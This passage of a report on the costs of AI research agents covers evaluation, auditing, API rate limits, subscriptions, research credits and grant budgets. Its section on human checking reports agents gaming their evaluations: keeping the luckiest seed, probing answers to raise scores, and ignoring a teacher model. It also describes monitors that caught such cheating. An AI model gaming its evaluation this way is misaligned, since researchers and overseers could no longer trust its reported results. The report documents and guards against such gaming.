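More attempts also make the best score less trustworthy. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about two points (one standard deviation). The highest score will then be about five points above the average, purely by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results. Retesting the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it corrects this bias, but also costs money.

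### Why evaluation multiplies the bill

An agent's first result is usually one score from one model on one test. To find out whether an improvement is real, a group has to repeat the measurement and try other models and tests.

Repeats matter because training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed", and a different seed gives a slightly different result. The Dublin agent accepted one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is one picture in the standard 10,000-picture test set for that task. Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for repeating every accepted experiment with several seeds, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

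A large gain on a single benchmark can be misleading. Chen and colleagues let one team of agents optimise against only one test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document to take over a model. The winning method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score on that test. It closed 2% of the distance on a second test of the same weakness and made the model 12% worse on a third.

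Each of these checks multiplies the number of runs. Comparing a new method with a standard one on three models, with five seeds each, takes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 training runs. If the study is of an agent, the software around the model is another variable.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives examples of evaluation costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. Each run cost less than $2, but the project tested nine models on nine benchmarks. Running each combination eight times instead of once would have cost about $320,000.

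A group that runs each task only once cannot learn whether an agent is reliable. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single try to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight tries.

The choice of agent software greatly affects cost but sometimes has little effect on quality. One study that the article describes found a 33-fold spread in cost between set-ups on identical tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, a set-up using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while one using GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. Testing a few set-ups on a small sample before the main evaluation can save many times what it costs.

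PaperBench, which tests agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers, is more expensive still. One evaluation costs about $9,500, mostly for tokens, so testing six models three times each would cost about $171,000. These are April figures, many of them for models that are now old, and cheaper tokens should have lowered the total. Token prices matter less when most of the cost is training. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing machine-learning models, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each. At $2.95 an hour, each run costs about $35 and the full evaluation costs $2,832.

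A group can save money by testing agents only on benchmark tasks of medium difficulty. Hugging Face reports that keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts can cut a benchmark's cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while ranking agents in nearly the same order. Tasks that all agents or no agents solve add little information. The group can also reuse published results for standard methods instead of paying to test them again, and run a cheap test on every candidate before fully evaluating only those that do best.

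### What human checking costs

More evaluation will not catch every problem, because the evaluation may be faulty or the agent may have found a way around it. The April agents repeatedly found ways around theirs. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the version that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher model. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries.

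Deliberate cheating was rarer in August. Automated monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and two thirds of those reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Only one reached the top three of its leaderboard. For most groups, unintentional mistakes, such as the Dublin agent's repeated misreading of its own results, are probably the bigger danger.

No measurement in these studies shows how long it takes to audit one agent-written result. Ten hours is a reasonable planning figure for a result with a short report, a few thousand lines of code and a set of logs:

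- two hours to read the report and trace its main numbers back to the logs;
- three hours to read the training and scoring code, looking for test data that has leaked into training or settings that favour the new method;
- two hours to search the logs for failed runs, repeated seeds and comparisons that the report leaves out;
- two hours to repeat the main comparison on fresh data and examine the output, not counting processor time;
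- one hour to check the cited papers and whether the idea is new.

Ten hours of checking costs $600 at $60 an hour, about 40 times the token bill for the example run on GPT-6.2 Astra. At $150 an hour it costs $1,500. Checking a small change to familiar code might take half as long, while checking an unfamiliar method in messy code could take several days. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. However, their problem was unusually clear, and they could do much of the checking with a hidden test set.

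Good records shorten the auditor's work. In the August study, each agent had to describe its method before training, and the system locked the description so the agent could not change it to fit the results. One monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. A small group can imitate this by making the agent commit its plan to version control before each experiment. The auditor can then see what the agent planned to test and how many times it tried.

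### A worked budget

Suppose a university group wants to find a training method that makes a small open-weight model less sycophantic. It plans 20 agent runs like the example run, on GPT-6.2 Astra with twelve-hour storage, since the agents will often wait for training. Each run costs $17.05 in tokens and uses 20 H100-hours. The group expects three promising results and will audit each one. It will then compare the best method with a standard one in 30 training runs, each taking four GPU-hours including tests.

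People need 15 hours to write the brief and build the benchmark. They spend half an hour reviewing each of the 20 runs and 10 hours on each audit.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 × $17.05 | $341 |
| Experiment compute | 20 × 20 GPU-hours × $2.95 | $1,180 |
| Final evaluation | 30 × 4 GPU-hours × $2.95 | $354 |
| Brief and benchmark | 15 hours × $60 | $900 |
| First look at each run | 10 hours × $60 | $600 |
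| **Audits (largest item)** | 30 hours × $60 | **$1,800** |
| Total | | $5,175 |

The final evaluation is also experiment compute, but it has its own line because the group pays for it once per project rather than once per attempt. Writing the paper would add more human time.

Tokens make up 7% of the total cost, so a model at half the price would save only about $170. Experiments would cost more than the audits if each run needed more than about 31 GPU-hours, and more than all the human time if each run needed more than about 56. At $150 an hour, human time would cost $8,250 instead of $3,300, bringing the whole project to about $10,100.

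A group whose staff are already on salary might count only the $1,875 cost of tokens and processors, and decide to double the number of runs. Twenty more runs would add about $1,500 to that bill. If those runs were as productive as the first 20, they would also add 40 hours of reading and auditing, a full working week for someone who probably has other work.

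## Rate limits, subscriptions and research credits

The worked budget in the previous section sets aside $341 for tokens, but the 20 agents may not all be able to run at once, because providers limit how fast a customer can use tokens and how much it can spend in a month. Providers also sell flat-fee subscriptions that can be far cheaper than the API, and they give some researchers free access.

### Tiers and spending caps

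OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sort their API customers into tiers, with higher tiers allowing more tokens per minute and more spending. The table combines the limits in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits*, both from late November 2026, with those Google published in July. The last column is each spending cap divided by the cached cost of the example run on GPT-6.2 Astra ($14.86), Claude Fable 5.2 ($10.13) or Gemini 4 Carbon ($7.21).

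| Tier | How to qualify | Spending cap | Tokens per minute | Example runs within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | buy $5 of credits | $500 a month | 1 million | 33 |
| OpenAI Launch | buy $100 of credits | $5,000 a month | 4 million | 336 |
| OpenAI Grow | buy $500 of credits | $200,000 a month | 40 million | 13,400 |
| Anthropic Start | usage history or request | $500 a month | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | 49 |
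| Anthropic Build | usage history or request | $1,000 a month | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | 98 |
| Anthropic Scale | usage history or request | $200,000 a month | 4 million input, 800,000 output | 19,700 |
| Google Tier 1 | link a billing account | $250 | varies by model | 34 |
| Google Tier 2 | pay $100, wait 3 days | $2,000 | varies by model | 277 |
| Google Tier 3 | pay $1,000, wait 30 days | $20,000 to over $100,000 | varies by model | 2,770 or more |

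The Anthropic figures are for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a separate, larger limit, starting at 2 million input tokens a minute, so a group that reaches one model's limit can move some of its agents to the other.

At OpenAI, the $500 cap will rarely limit a paying group, because a group that has bought $500 of credits is already in the top tier. The tier thresholds are based on purchases, though, so a group that relies on donated credits may stay in a low tier until it buys some of its own.

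Anthropic publishes no such thresholds. It moves customers to higher tiers as they build a record of use, or customers can ask to move up. New customers may start in an "Evaluation" tier with limits below those in the table. The Start cap is low enough to affect an ordinary lab. Five students who each complete ten example runs on Fable 5.2 in a month would spend $506.

Google requires customers to wait as well as pay before they reach Tier 3, so a group that expects to need it before a deadline would need to make its first payment at least a month ahead. Google may also limit spending in any ten-minute period to $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in the two higher tiers. If the example run takes four hours on Gemini 4 Carbon, it costs about 30 cents per ten minutes, so about 33 agents could run at once in Tier 1. Running each of them once would use nearly all of the $250 cap.

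Limits used to be much tighter. Willison (2025) reported in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI had just raised its lowest GPT-5 limit from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. At 30,000, the example run would have stalled within its first few steps. Anthropic's top tier then allowed 2 million input tokens a minute, and its Start tier now allows the same on Opus 5.5.

Groups can also set lower caps of their own, which stop one runaway agent from spending the whole lab's money. OpenAI lets customers set a hard limit on each project, and Anthropic lets them set one on each "workspace", a subdivision of the account. OpenAI also has spend alerts, which send a warning but don't stop the agent. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google's project caps take about ten minutes to act, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. The site cites a developer whose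 charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes.

### How many agents can run at once

If the example run takes four hours, the agent reads about 100,000 tokens a minute, of which only about 900 are new, and writes about 330. How many agents can share an account then depends mostly on whether the provider counts re-read tokens towards the rate limit.

Anthropic does not count text read from a cache toward its input limits, which cover only new text, including text being stored for later. In 2025, OpenAI told developers that cached prompts did count, and its current guide to rate limits describes no exemption. Google does not address the question in its guide. Groq, which runs open-weight models for customers, excludes cached tokens, but only after it has processed a request, so a burst of long prompts can still hit the limit.

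With a limit of 1 million input tokens a minute, a group could run about 10 agents in parallel if cached text counts toward the limit, and about 1,100 if it does not. Assuming cached text counts, OpenAI's three tiers would allow roughly 10, 40 and 400 agents on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The example agent would reach Anthropic's output limit before its input limit, because the output limit is always a fifth of the input limit and the agent writes more than a third as many tokens as it newly reads. On Fable 5.2, the Start tier's output limit allows about 300 agents at once, while its input limit allows nearly 550. But the monthly spending cap covers only 49 runs, so a group in that tier will reach the cap long before it reaches the tokens-per-minute limits.

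These figures are averages over the whole run. The prompt grows from 20,000 tokens to 219,000, so near the end the agent reads almost twice as much per minute as it does on average. Ten agents that start together in OpenAI's lowest tier would reach the limit about halfway through, and only five could finish at full speed. Staggering the starts avoids this because some agents then have short prompts while others have long ones.

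The number of agents that can run at once also depends on how fast they work. Four hours for 200 steps is 72 seconds a step, which is realistic if the agent often waits for code to run. An agent that takes 15 seconds a step would finish in 50 minutes and read about 480,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI's lowest tier would allow only two such agents at once.

Anthropic's exemption for cached text ends when the stored copy expires. The next request then counts in full, averaging about 119,500 tokens in the example run. If four training jobs end in the same minute and four agents resume with expired caches, their requests nearly fill the Start tier's input limit for Fable 5.2, and a fifth agent would have to wait. Giving each agent a short summary before a long job, which the section on the token bill recommends to reduce cost, also helps agents stay within the limit.

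OpenAI estimates the size of each request from the length of the prompt or the maximum reply length that the software asks for, whichever is larger, so an agent that routinely asks for room to write 100,000 tokens can use up its rate limit with short prompts. Anthropic counts only the output that the model actually produces. OpenAI also advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from 10 agents to 400 at that pace would take about two and a half hours.

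A group can test whether cached text counts toward OpenAI's rate limit on its own account by sending the same 200,000-token prompt twice in quick succession. Replies can include the number of tokens remaining under the limit. If the second request lowers that number by roughly 200,000, cached text counts toward the limit. The test costs about $2 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Jobs that don't depend on each other can avoid the ordinary limits through batch processing, which has separate ones. Google limits the number of tokens waiting in the batch queue. In July, Tier 1 customers could queue 5 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, exactly enough for the 500 papers of 10,000 tokens each in the earlier example. Tier 2 customers could queue a hundred times as many.

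### What waiting costs

An agent that hits a per-minute limit usually loses seconds or minutes. Well-designed software waits as long as the provider's error response specifies before retrying. Some software retries immediately, which makes the problem worse at OpenAI because failed requests also count towards the limit.

A monthly cap can stop work for weeks. When a customer reaches its cap, Anthropic's API refuses all requests until the first day of the next month unless the customer moves to a higher tier. The error has the same general type as the one for a per-minute limit but gives no waiting time, and automatic retries keep failing. An agent that hits the cap on a Friday evening may still be retrying on Monday morning, so the software should recognise the specific error and alert someone.

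The cost of reaching a spending cap depends on whether the group is paying for hardware that sits idle until access returns. Suppose a group has reserved eight H100s at $2.95 an hour each and reaches the $500 cap ten days before the end of the month. The idle processors cost $566 a day, or about $5,700 by the time access returns. If the group rents processors by the hour and can release them, it pays almost nothing for the same delay.

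The cost of a missed deadline is harder to estimate. If a paper has to wait four months for the next conference and the researcher then needs two weeks to update the comparisons, the extra work costs $4,800 at $60 an hour. This figure excludes the risk that another group publishes first. For a doctoral student close to the end of their funding, the four-month delay could matter far more than any of these costs.

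Most of these problems are cheap to prevent. Buying $500 of OpenAI credits raises the limit from 1 million tokens a minute to 40 million, and the group can still spend the credits on its research. Keeping a small balance with a second provider lets the group continue working if the first has an outage or caps its usage, although switching models partway through a study can spoil the comparison. The group should also request any rate limit increase before it reserves processors, since the provider may take time to decide or may refuse.

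### What a subscription buys

A subscription gives one person access to a provider's models for a flat monthly fee, up to a usage cap. ChatGPT plans cost $20, $100 and $200 a month in April (Roya News, *ChatGPT Launches New Subscription Priced at $100*, 2026). The more expensive plans mainly offer a higher cap.

Subscriptions can give heavy users a large discount. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported that the use available on a $200 ChatGPT plan could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices, or 70 times the fee. At December prices, $14,000 would pay for about 940 example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 13 for $200.

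The $14,000 is a ceiling that few subscribers will come near, because they would have to use their whole allowance throughout the month. The estimate dates from June, before two rounds of new models and prices. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the plan would provide seven times as much use as the same money spent on the API.

A provider can afford this only if most subscribers use a small part of their allowance, or if serving a token costs it much less than the API price. Both are probably true. Agents make the first condition less likely to hold because they can work through the night, unlike a person typing questions. Providers therefore have a strong reason to lower caps, raise fees or restrict agents as more subscribers use them. In June, Morales described subscriptions as hitting a "pricing wall", with companies turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last.

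The free plans for academics also became less generous per person during 2026. In July OpenAI offered its academic users access to its most advanced models, higher usage limits and places for four collaborators. In November it offered new recipients the $20 plan and places for two collaborators.

A group that relies on a subscription should know what the same work would cost through the API, because a grant budget based on the subscription price would not cover the difference. If a group completes 100 example runs a month on a $200 plan and then has to move them to the API, its bill rises to $1,486 a month, an increase of about $15,400 a year.

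Permission to run an unattended agent on a subscription depends on the software as well as the plan. Several plans include the provider's own agents. OpenAI's academic seats, for instance, cover Codex and ChatGPT Work, which handles longer projects. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their free seats, neither gave researchers permission to connect a seat to agent software they had written themselves. It is safest to assume that a seat covers one person using the provider's own applications, and that a custom agent running overnight needs an API key and is billed at API prices. A group should read the current terms before leaving any agent alone on a subscription, because a suspended account could cost more than the group saved on tokens.

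Using the API for final experiments also has a scientific benefit, because its token counts let a group report exactly what its agent cost, whereas a subscriber sees mainly how much of the allowance is left. Subscriptions suit the earlier stages, when a researcher is reading, trying out code and working out whether an idea deserves a proper test.

### Free seats

OpenAI runs the largest giveaway. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (July 2026), it promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Applicants had to work at a recognised, degree-granting college or university with a high level of research activity, so staff at independent AI safety nonprofits do not qualify.

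Demand quickly exceeded supply. By August 10, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications. Each applicant could bring up to four collaborators, so these applications could have filled up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI held a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats. If every application had been eligible and had asked for all five places, the chance of winning would have been about 15%.

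In November the company expanded the programme to up to 200,000 researchers. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the next round has 50,000 grants, each giving ChatGPT Plus to the recipient and up to two collaborators. Applications opened on November 23 on a first-come, first-served basis, which suits groups that were watching for the announcement. The lottery gave late and early applicants the same odds.

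Three Plus seats would cost $720 a year at the April price, which is a useful gift to a doctoral student but a small part of a research budget. At API prices, $720 would buy 48 example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra. The seats may allow more work than that inside OpenAI's applications. If Plus offered as much use per dollar as the $200 plan in Morales's estimate, each seat could provide up to $1,400 of use a month, but no published figure shows that Plus offers that much.

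Anthropic's version is smaller and open to more kinds of organisation. *Expanding our support for scientists*, from August, announced 10,000 seats for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. Applicants must be principal investigators (the people who lead research groups) or the equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution, and Anthropic decides who is eligible.

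Each successful applicant can add up to 25 lab members, according to the University of Rhode Island. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*, a help page for engineering staff, puts the normal price of ten standard seats at about $2,400 a year. Ten premium seats at the discounted price would cost $1,800. A lab could reasonably use free seats for most members and buy premium seats only for the two or three who keep hitting their limits.

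Anthropic allows one discounted plan per lab, requires a payment method at sign-up, and does not let labs transfer the discount or exchange it for cash. If a lab doesn't use its plan for 90 days, Anthropic may return it to the standard price after emailing the administrator. The promotional price lasts 12 months, so a ten-person lab that keeps the plan should budget about $2,400 for the second year.

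Joining a programme can also add administrative work. Maryland's engineering school, which already has its own Claude plan, warns that a lab joining the scientists' programme will belong to two separate organisations. Members have to switch between them and cannot see work saved in one from the other. The school still thinks the savings are worthwhile for most labs. Anthropic intends the programme for small groups whose institutions have no campus-wide agreement, so the first step is to ask the university what it already pays for.

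### Credits

API credits are worth more to someone who runs agents, because agent software can use them directly. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which began in May 2025, offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Any researcher may apply, and Anthropic judges applications on merit. The programme first supported mostly biology and has since opened to other fields, including work that needs heavy computing.

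The awards have grown since an earlier round in 2026, which offered up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The cloud company Modal added up to $2,000 of computing for some of those projects. By late October the programme had supported hundreds of projects. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners, so some researchers may be able to get help through an organisation they already deal with.

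| Award | What the group receives | Value at list price | Example runs the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November round | three Plus seats | $720 a year | 48 on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | ten standard seats | $2,400 a year | 237 on Fable 5.2 |
| AI for Science, earlier 2026 round | credits | up to $30,000 | 2,960 on Fable 5.2 |
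| AI for Science, since August | credits | up to $50,000 | 4,940 on Fable 5.2 |

For the two seat programmes, the last column is only a comparison, because a seat does not pay for API use. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* describes the AI for Science award as "extra usage credits", so a group that wants to run its own agent software should confirm that the credits work with an API key as well as in Anthropic's applications.

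The field of research can also affect what the credits buy. Anthropic limits biologists and chemists to its Opus models for now, because Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development whose answers might help someone do harm. The table's conversion of credits into Fable runs therefore does not apply to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run smaller credit programmes for outside researchers, called the Researcher Access Program and the External Researcher Access Program respectively, and Google has offered credits to academics. Credit amounts and deadlines change, so applicants should check the current terms. Each $1,000 of credits pays for about 67 example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, 98 on Fable 5.2 or 138 on Gemini 4 Carbon.

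A large award can be hard to use. Suppose a group wins $50,000 in credits and spends it all on runs like those in the worked budget, each with 20 GPU-hours of experiments and half an hour of human review. The credits would cover about 4,900 runs, but the experiments would cost around $290,000 and the initial review would take nearly 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's working time. Modal's $2,000 would pay for about 680 GPU-hours at the H100 price, enough for 34 of the runs.

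Credits on this scale make more sense for projects that use many tokens and little else, such as searching for computer-checkable mathematical proofs, reading thousands of papers, or testing how models behave in long simulated conversations. A group whose experiments involve a lot of model training will usually run short of processors first, and may get more from a public computing allocation than from another $20,000 of credits.

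Account limits can also delay the use of donated credits. If Anthropic applied its ordinary Build cap of $1,000 a month to them, a $50,000 award would take more than four years to spend. A recipient should ask for a suitable tier when it accepts the award, and find out when the credits expire.

Whether research credits are worth applying for depends on how much the group would otherwise spend on tokens. Two days of a researcher's time cost $960 at $60 an hour. If the group would otherwise have bought $50,000 of tokens, a 2% chance of success justifies applying. If it needs only the $341 of tokens in the worked budget, the application costs more than the tokens, even if success is certain. Free seats take less time to apply for, so they are worth trying for at almost any size.

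### Depending on the companies under study

OpenAI argues that the benefits of advanced AI should not go mainly to a few companies and rich laboratories, and that researchers know better than it does which questions to pursue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI should equip scientists instead of trying to solve every problem itself, according to Outlook Business. The argument is strong for a group with little money, because someone who has never run an agent can use a free seat to learn what agents do well and badly before asking a funder for thousands of dollars.

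OpenAI also has some evidence that heavier users take on more ambitious tasks. Among scientists on ChatGPT, the top fifth of users in each field devoted nearly 7% of their requests to tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. People with bigger projects may use the tools more, so this does not show that free access makes research more ambitious.

The companies benefit too. Researchers who learn one company's tools may start paying for them when the free year ends, and OpenAI says it wants their feedback to improve its models. Free access also costs OpenAI less than the list price suggests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, linked the July programme to OpenAI's success in cutting the cost of running its agents.

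For most scientists, accepting research credits from an AI company is an ordinary commercial relationship. A chemist who uses a company's software for free has no particular reason to go easy on the company. But if a safety research group uses Anthropic's credits to test Claude for deception, the company it is judging also decides whether the group can afford next year's tests.

Credits can influence research even if the provider makes no threats. A provider chooses which proposals to support, and it may prefer questions it finds useful over questions that would embarrass it. Credits work only on the donor's models, so researchers may study those models more and competitors' models less, regardless of the scientific reasons for choosing between them. A researcher who hopes for a renewal may also soften a conclusion without quite noticing. These pressures remain even though neither company's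 announcement of its science programme sets conditions on what recipients may publish.

Independence from donors is often cheap, however. Twenty example runs on Fable 5.2 cost about $203, and most groups that can pay a researcher can afford that much for the experiments behind their main conclusions. They can keep donated credits for exploration, writing code, or studies in which the donor has no stake. They should also report the donation and its value in the paper.

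Large evaluations are harder to keep independent of the companies that provide credits. A group that wants to repeat the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost about $40,000, may have no way to pay without them. It can reduce the problem by taking credits from several providers and choosing the test and the analysis before it sees any results. It can also set aside enough unrestricted money to rerun the most important comparisons if a provider withdraws its support. If those comparisons took 200 example runs, the reserve would be about $2,000 on Fable 5.2 or $3,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

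## What grants can pay for

Free seats and donated credits rarely cover a whole project, so most groups that run agents regularly will need a grant for some of the work. A grant is large compared with the cost of an agent run, but salaries and overheads take up most of it, and university rules can make the rest hard to spend on tokens.

### How large the awards are

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, the call for its core computing programme, describes typical projects as costing $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three to four years. A project can receive at most $1 million, and NSF discourages budgets above $300,000 in any year. Arizona State University's summary of the call, also titled *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, lists programme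 funding of up to $280 million a year for an estimated 400 to 600 awards.

A few groups win far larger grants. NSF's *New funding opportunity* announces a round of Expeditions in Computing, which offers up to $15 million per project over up to seven years. NSF expects to make only two to four awards per competition.

The nearest European equivalent is probably the European Research Council's Starting Grant for early-career researchers. It normally pays up to €1.5 million over five years, including a flat 25% for overheads, which leaves about €240,000 a year for research. If a postdoc and two doctoral students cost €170,000 a year, the group has €70,000 for the lead researcher's time, travel, equipment and tokens.

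American awards have become harder to get. In August, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying *Nature*'s reporting, put the number of new NSF awards for the fiscal year at about 6,100, which is 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the lowest since the early 1980s. One cause was that $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that the core programmes could not use. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on its grants nine days before the fiscal year ended.

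Another cause was that NSF, which used to fund many awards in yearly instalments, now mostly commits the full sum at the start, so the same budget supports fewer new awards. A group whose award is fully funded up front doesn't have to worry that next year's instalment will be late, but it could still lose the grant, since Quinn also describes mass cancellations of existing grants.

### One award, line by line

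An award of $200,000 a year is in the middle of NSF's typical range. The hypothetical budget below assumes the award supports two doctoral students and a small part of the lead researcher's salary. Indirect costs are the share the university takes for buildings, administration and other overheads. Each American research university negotiates its own rate with the government, often between 50% and 60%, and the example uses 55%.

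| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition | two students at $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Student pay and benefits | two students at $42,000 | $84,000 |
| Lead researcher's pay | a few weeks in summer | $10,000 |
| Travel and publication fees | | $5,000 |
| Indirect costs | 55% of everything except tuition | $56,774 |
| **Left for tokens** | | **$4,226** |
| Total | | $200,000 |

About 2% of the award is left for tokens. If the group gets its processors free, that pays for 284 example runs a year on GPT-6.2 Astra or 417 on Claude Fable 5.2. If it has to rent them, the money covers two projects like the one budgeted in the section on experiments, at $1,875 each for tokens and processor time.

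If pay rises by 3% a year and the award stays flat, the token budget falls to about $1,400 in the second year, and by the third year the group's other costs alone exceed the award. An applicant can avoid this by including pay rises in the request, but only up to the $1 million maximum.

The group could also hire one student instead of two. That would free about $55,000 a year for tokens after overheads, enough for nearly 3,700 more example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra. But a first look at the results, at half an hour per run, would take about 1,850 hours, roughly a full working year, and the group would have one less person to do it. A smaller shift makes more sense, such as halving the lead researcher's summer pay, which would more than double the token budget.

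The amount left for tokens depends heavily on the indirect rate. US federal rules allow institutions without a negotiated rate to charge 15%, and at that rate the same award would leave about $40,000 a year.

### What laboratories have spent

Some groups already spend far more than $4,226. *Nature* reported in May 2026 that James Zou, who leads an AI research group at Stanford University, had spent well over $100,000 on AI, comparable to the cost of a Stanford postdoc. A postdoc is a yearly cost, so if the bill built up over two years, it would equal only half the cost of a postdoc for that period. Other researchers in the article doubted that such spending is worthwhile. At the example university, $100,000 of tokens would take $155,000 out of a grant, more than three quarters of the $200,000 award.

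Projects outside computer science can also run up large bills. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a particle physics paper, documents its use of agents over about two months. Checking the results took 410,000 processor-core hours, which the paper values at $6,000 to $20,000. The tokens would have cost about as much at published prices. Even $6,000 is more than the example award leaves for tokens in a year.

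The physicists did not pay those prices because they used a subscription, which can cost far less. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes agents that translate research mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The work on seven papers took six months of a $200-a-month plan, or about $1,200. The same tokens would have cost $13,681 through the API, more than 11 times as much.

These records also show that token estimates quickly go out of date. The agents in *Beyond the Library* re-read 14.7 billion cached tokens, which alone would cost $2,940 on Fable 5.2 and $5,880 on GPT-6.2 Astra at December prices.

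### Overheads on tokens

American universities normally charge indirect costs on API spending. Federal rules apply the indirect cost rate to a base that includes salaries, supplies, travel and purchased services such as API access, but excludes tuition and equipment, among other things. At a 55% rate, the $14.86 example run on GPT-6.2 Astra costs the grant $23.03.

Indirect costs give groups a reason to buy hardware. A server that costs at least $10,000 usually counts as equipment, which is exempt from indirect costs. At a 55% indirect cost rate, $15,500 of grant money therefore buys either a $15,500 server or $10,000 of tokens. The server is only useful if the group can run a good enough open-weight model on it, and someone has to maintain it. Some universities have waived indirect costs on commercial cloud computing, and groups there can ask whether the waiver also covers tokens.

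UK research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost, and universities calculate overheads from the number of researchers on the project. So buying £1,000 of tokens adds nothing to the overheads, but the university has to cover £200 itself. A European Research Council grant adds a flat 25% for overheads, so €1,000 of tokens uses €1,250 of the award.

Donated credits usually avoid all of this because the group spends no grant money on them.

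### Grants for AI safety

Safety researchers can also apply to funders that expect to pay for model use. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, planned to spend about $40 million on a call for technical safety research that year. The call covered grants ranging from a few thousand dollars of API credits to funding to launch a new research organisation. A researcher who already had a salary could therefore apply for credits alone.

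The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025 with £15 million. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project and could provide cloud computing from Amazon in addition to the cash. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million and announced its first 60 awards.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. It also arranged computing time through the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and model access through OpenAI. This saves grant money, but a group that studies OpenAI's models would depend partly on the company it is evaluating.

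The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, tends to make smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Applicants can include computing costs in their budgets. All four funders change their terms between rounds, so applicants should check the current call.

Private funders often limit overheads to 10% or 15%, which leaves more for research. Suppose a small nonprofit wins $150,000 for one year and charges overheads of 10% on its direct costs. After paying overheads, $110,000 for one researcher and $3,000 for travel, it has about $23,400 left. That would pay for nearly 1,600 example runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and is more than five times what the larger NSF award leaves for tokens each year. However, this comparison overstates the nonprofit's advantage if it has to rent processors that a university group can use for free.

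### Why a group may be unable to spend the money

Researchers can't always spend grant money on tokens, even when the grant is large enough to cover them. In October 2026, one report described a university that refused to let a grant cover tokens, but this single anecdote does not show how common such refusals are.

US federal rules allow grants to pay for AI research agents as a direct cost, but the cost must be necessary and reasonable, benefit the particular award that pays for it, and be adequately documented. A university must also treat similar costs consistently. Computing services for a specific experiment would normally meet these requirements.

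A chatbot subscription is harder to justify because a researcher might use it for three different grants, a lecture and a reference letter in the same week. That makes it look like office software, which universities usually pay for from indirect costs. If the university already provides a chatbot to everyone, the finance office may also ask why a grant should buy another. An API account that only one project uses is easier to justify because the bill shows what that project consumed.

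This can lead a group to choose the more expensive option. The mathematics in *Beyond the Library* cost far less on a subscription than it would have through the API, but the API bill would be easier to charge to a grant. A group that wants to charge a subscription should ask its research office before applying for the grant, and propose a subscription that a named person will use only for the project.

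#### Prices change faster than budgets

An applicant may write a budget a year before the project starts and five years before it ends. No one can reliably forecast token prices that far ahead, because the cost of the example run on OpenAI's best model halved in about two months. Even if runs get cheaper, the total bill may not fall, since a group may run more agents or give them longer tasks.

NSF is encouraging both longer and shorter awards. In August, it released 12 funding calls worth over $1.5 billion, with more flexible award periods. In September, Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that NSF would let exceptional researchers request awards of five years or more. He also wrote that it would expand short grants with applications of a few pages and quick decisions.

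The short grants suit agent research well because a group could use one to measure its costs on the real task and then base a larger application on the results. For a five-year award, it is more honest to budget the first year in detail and make a simple assumption about later years, such as constant spending in dollars, than to give a precise forecast.

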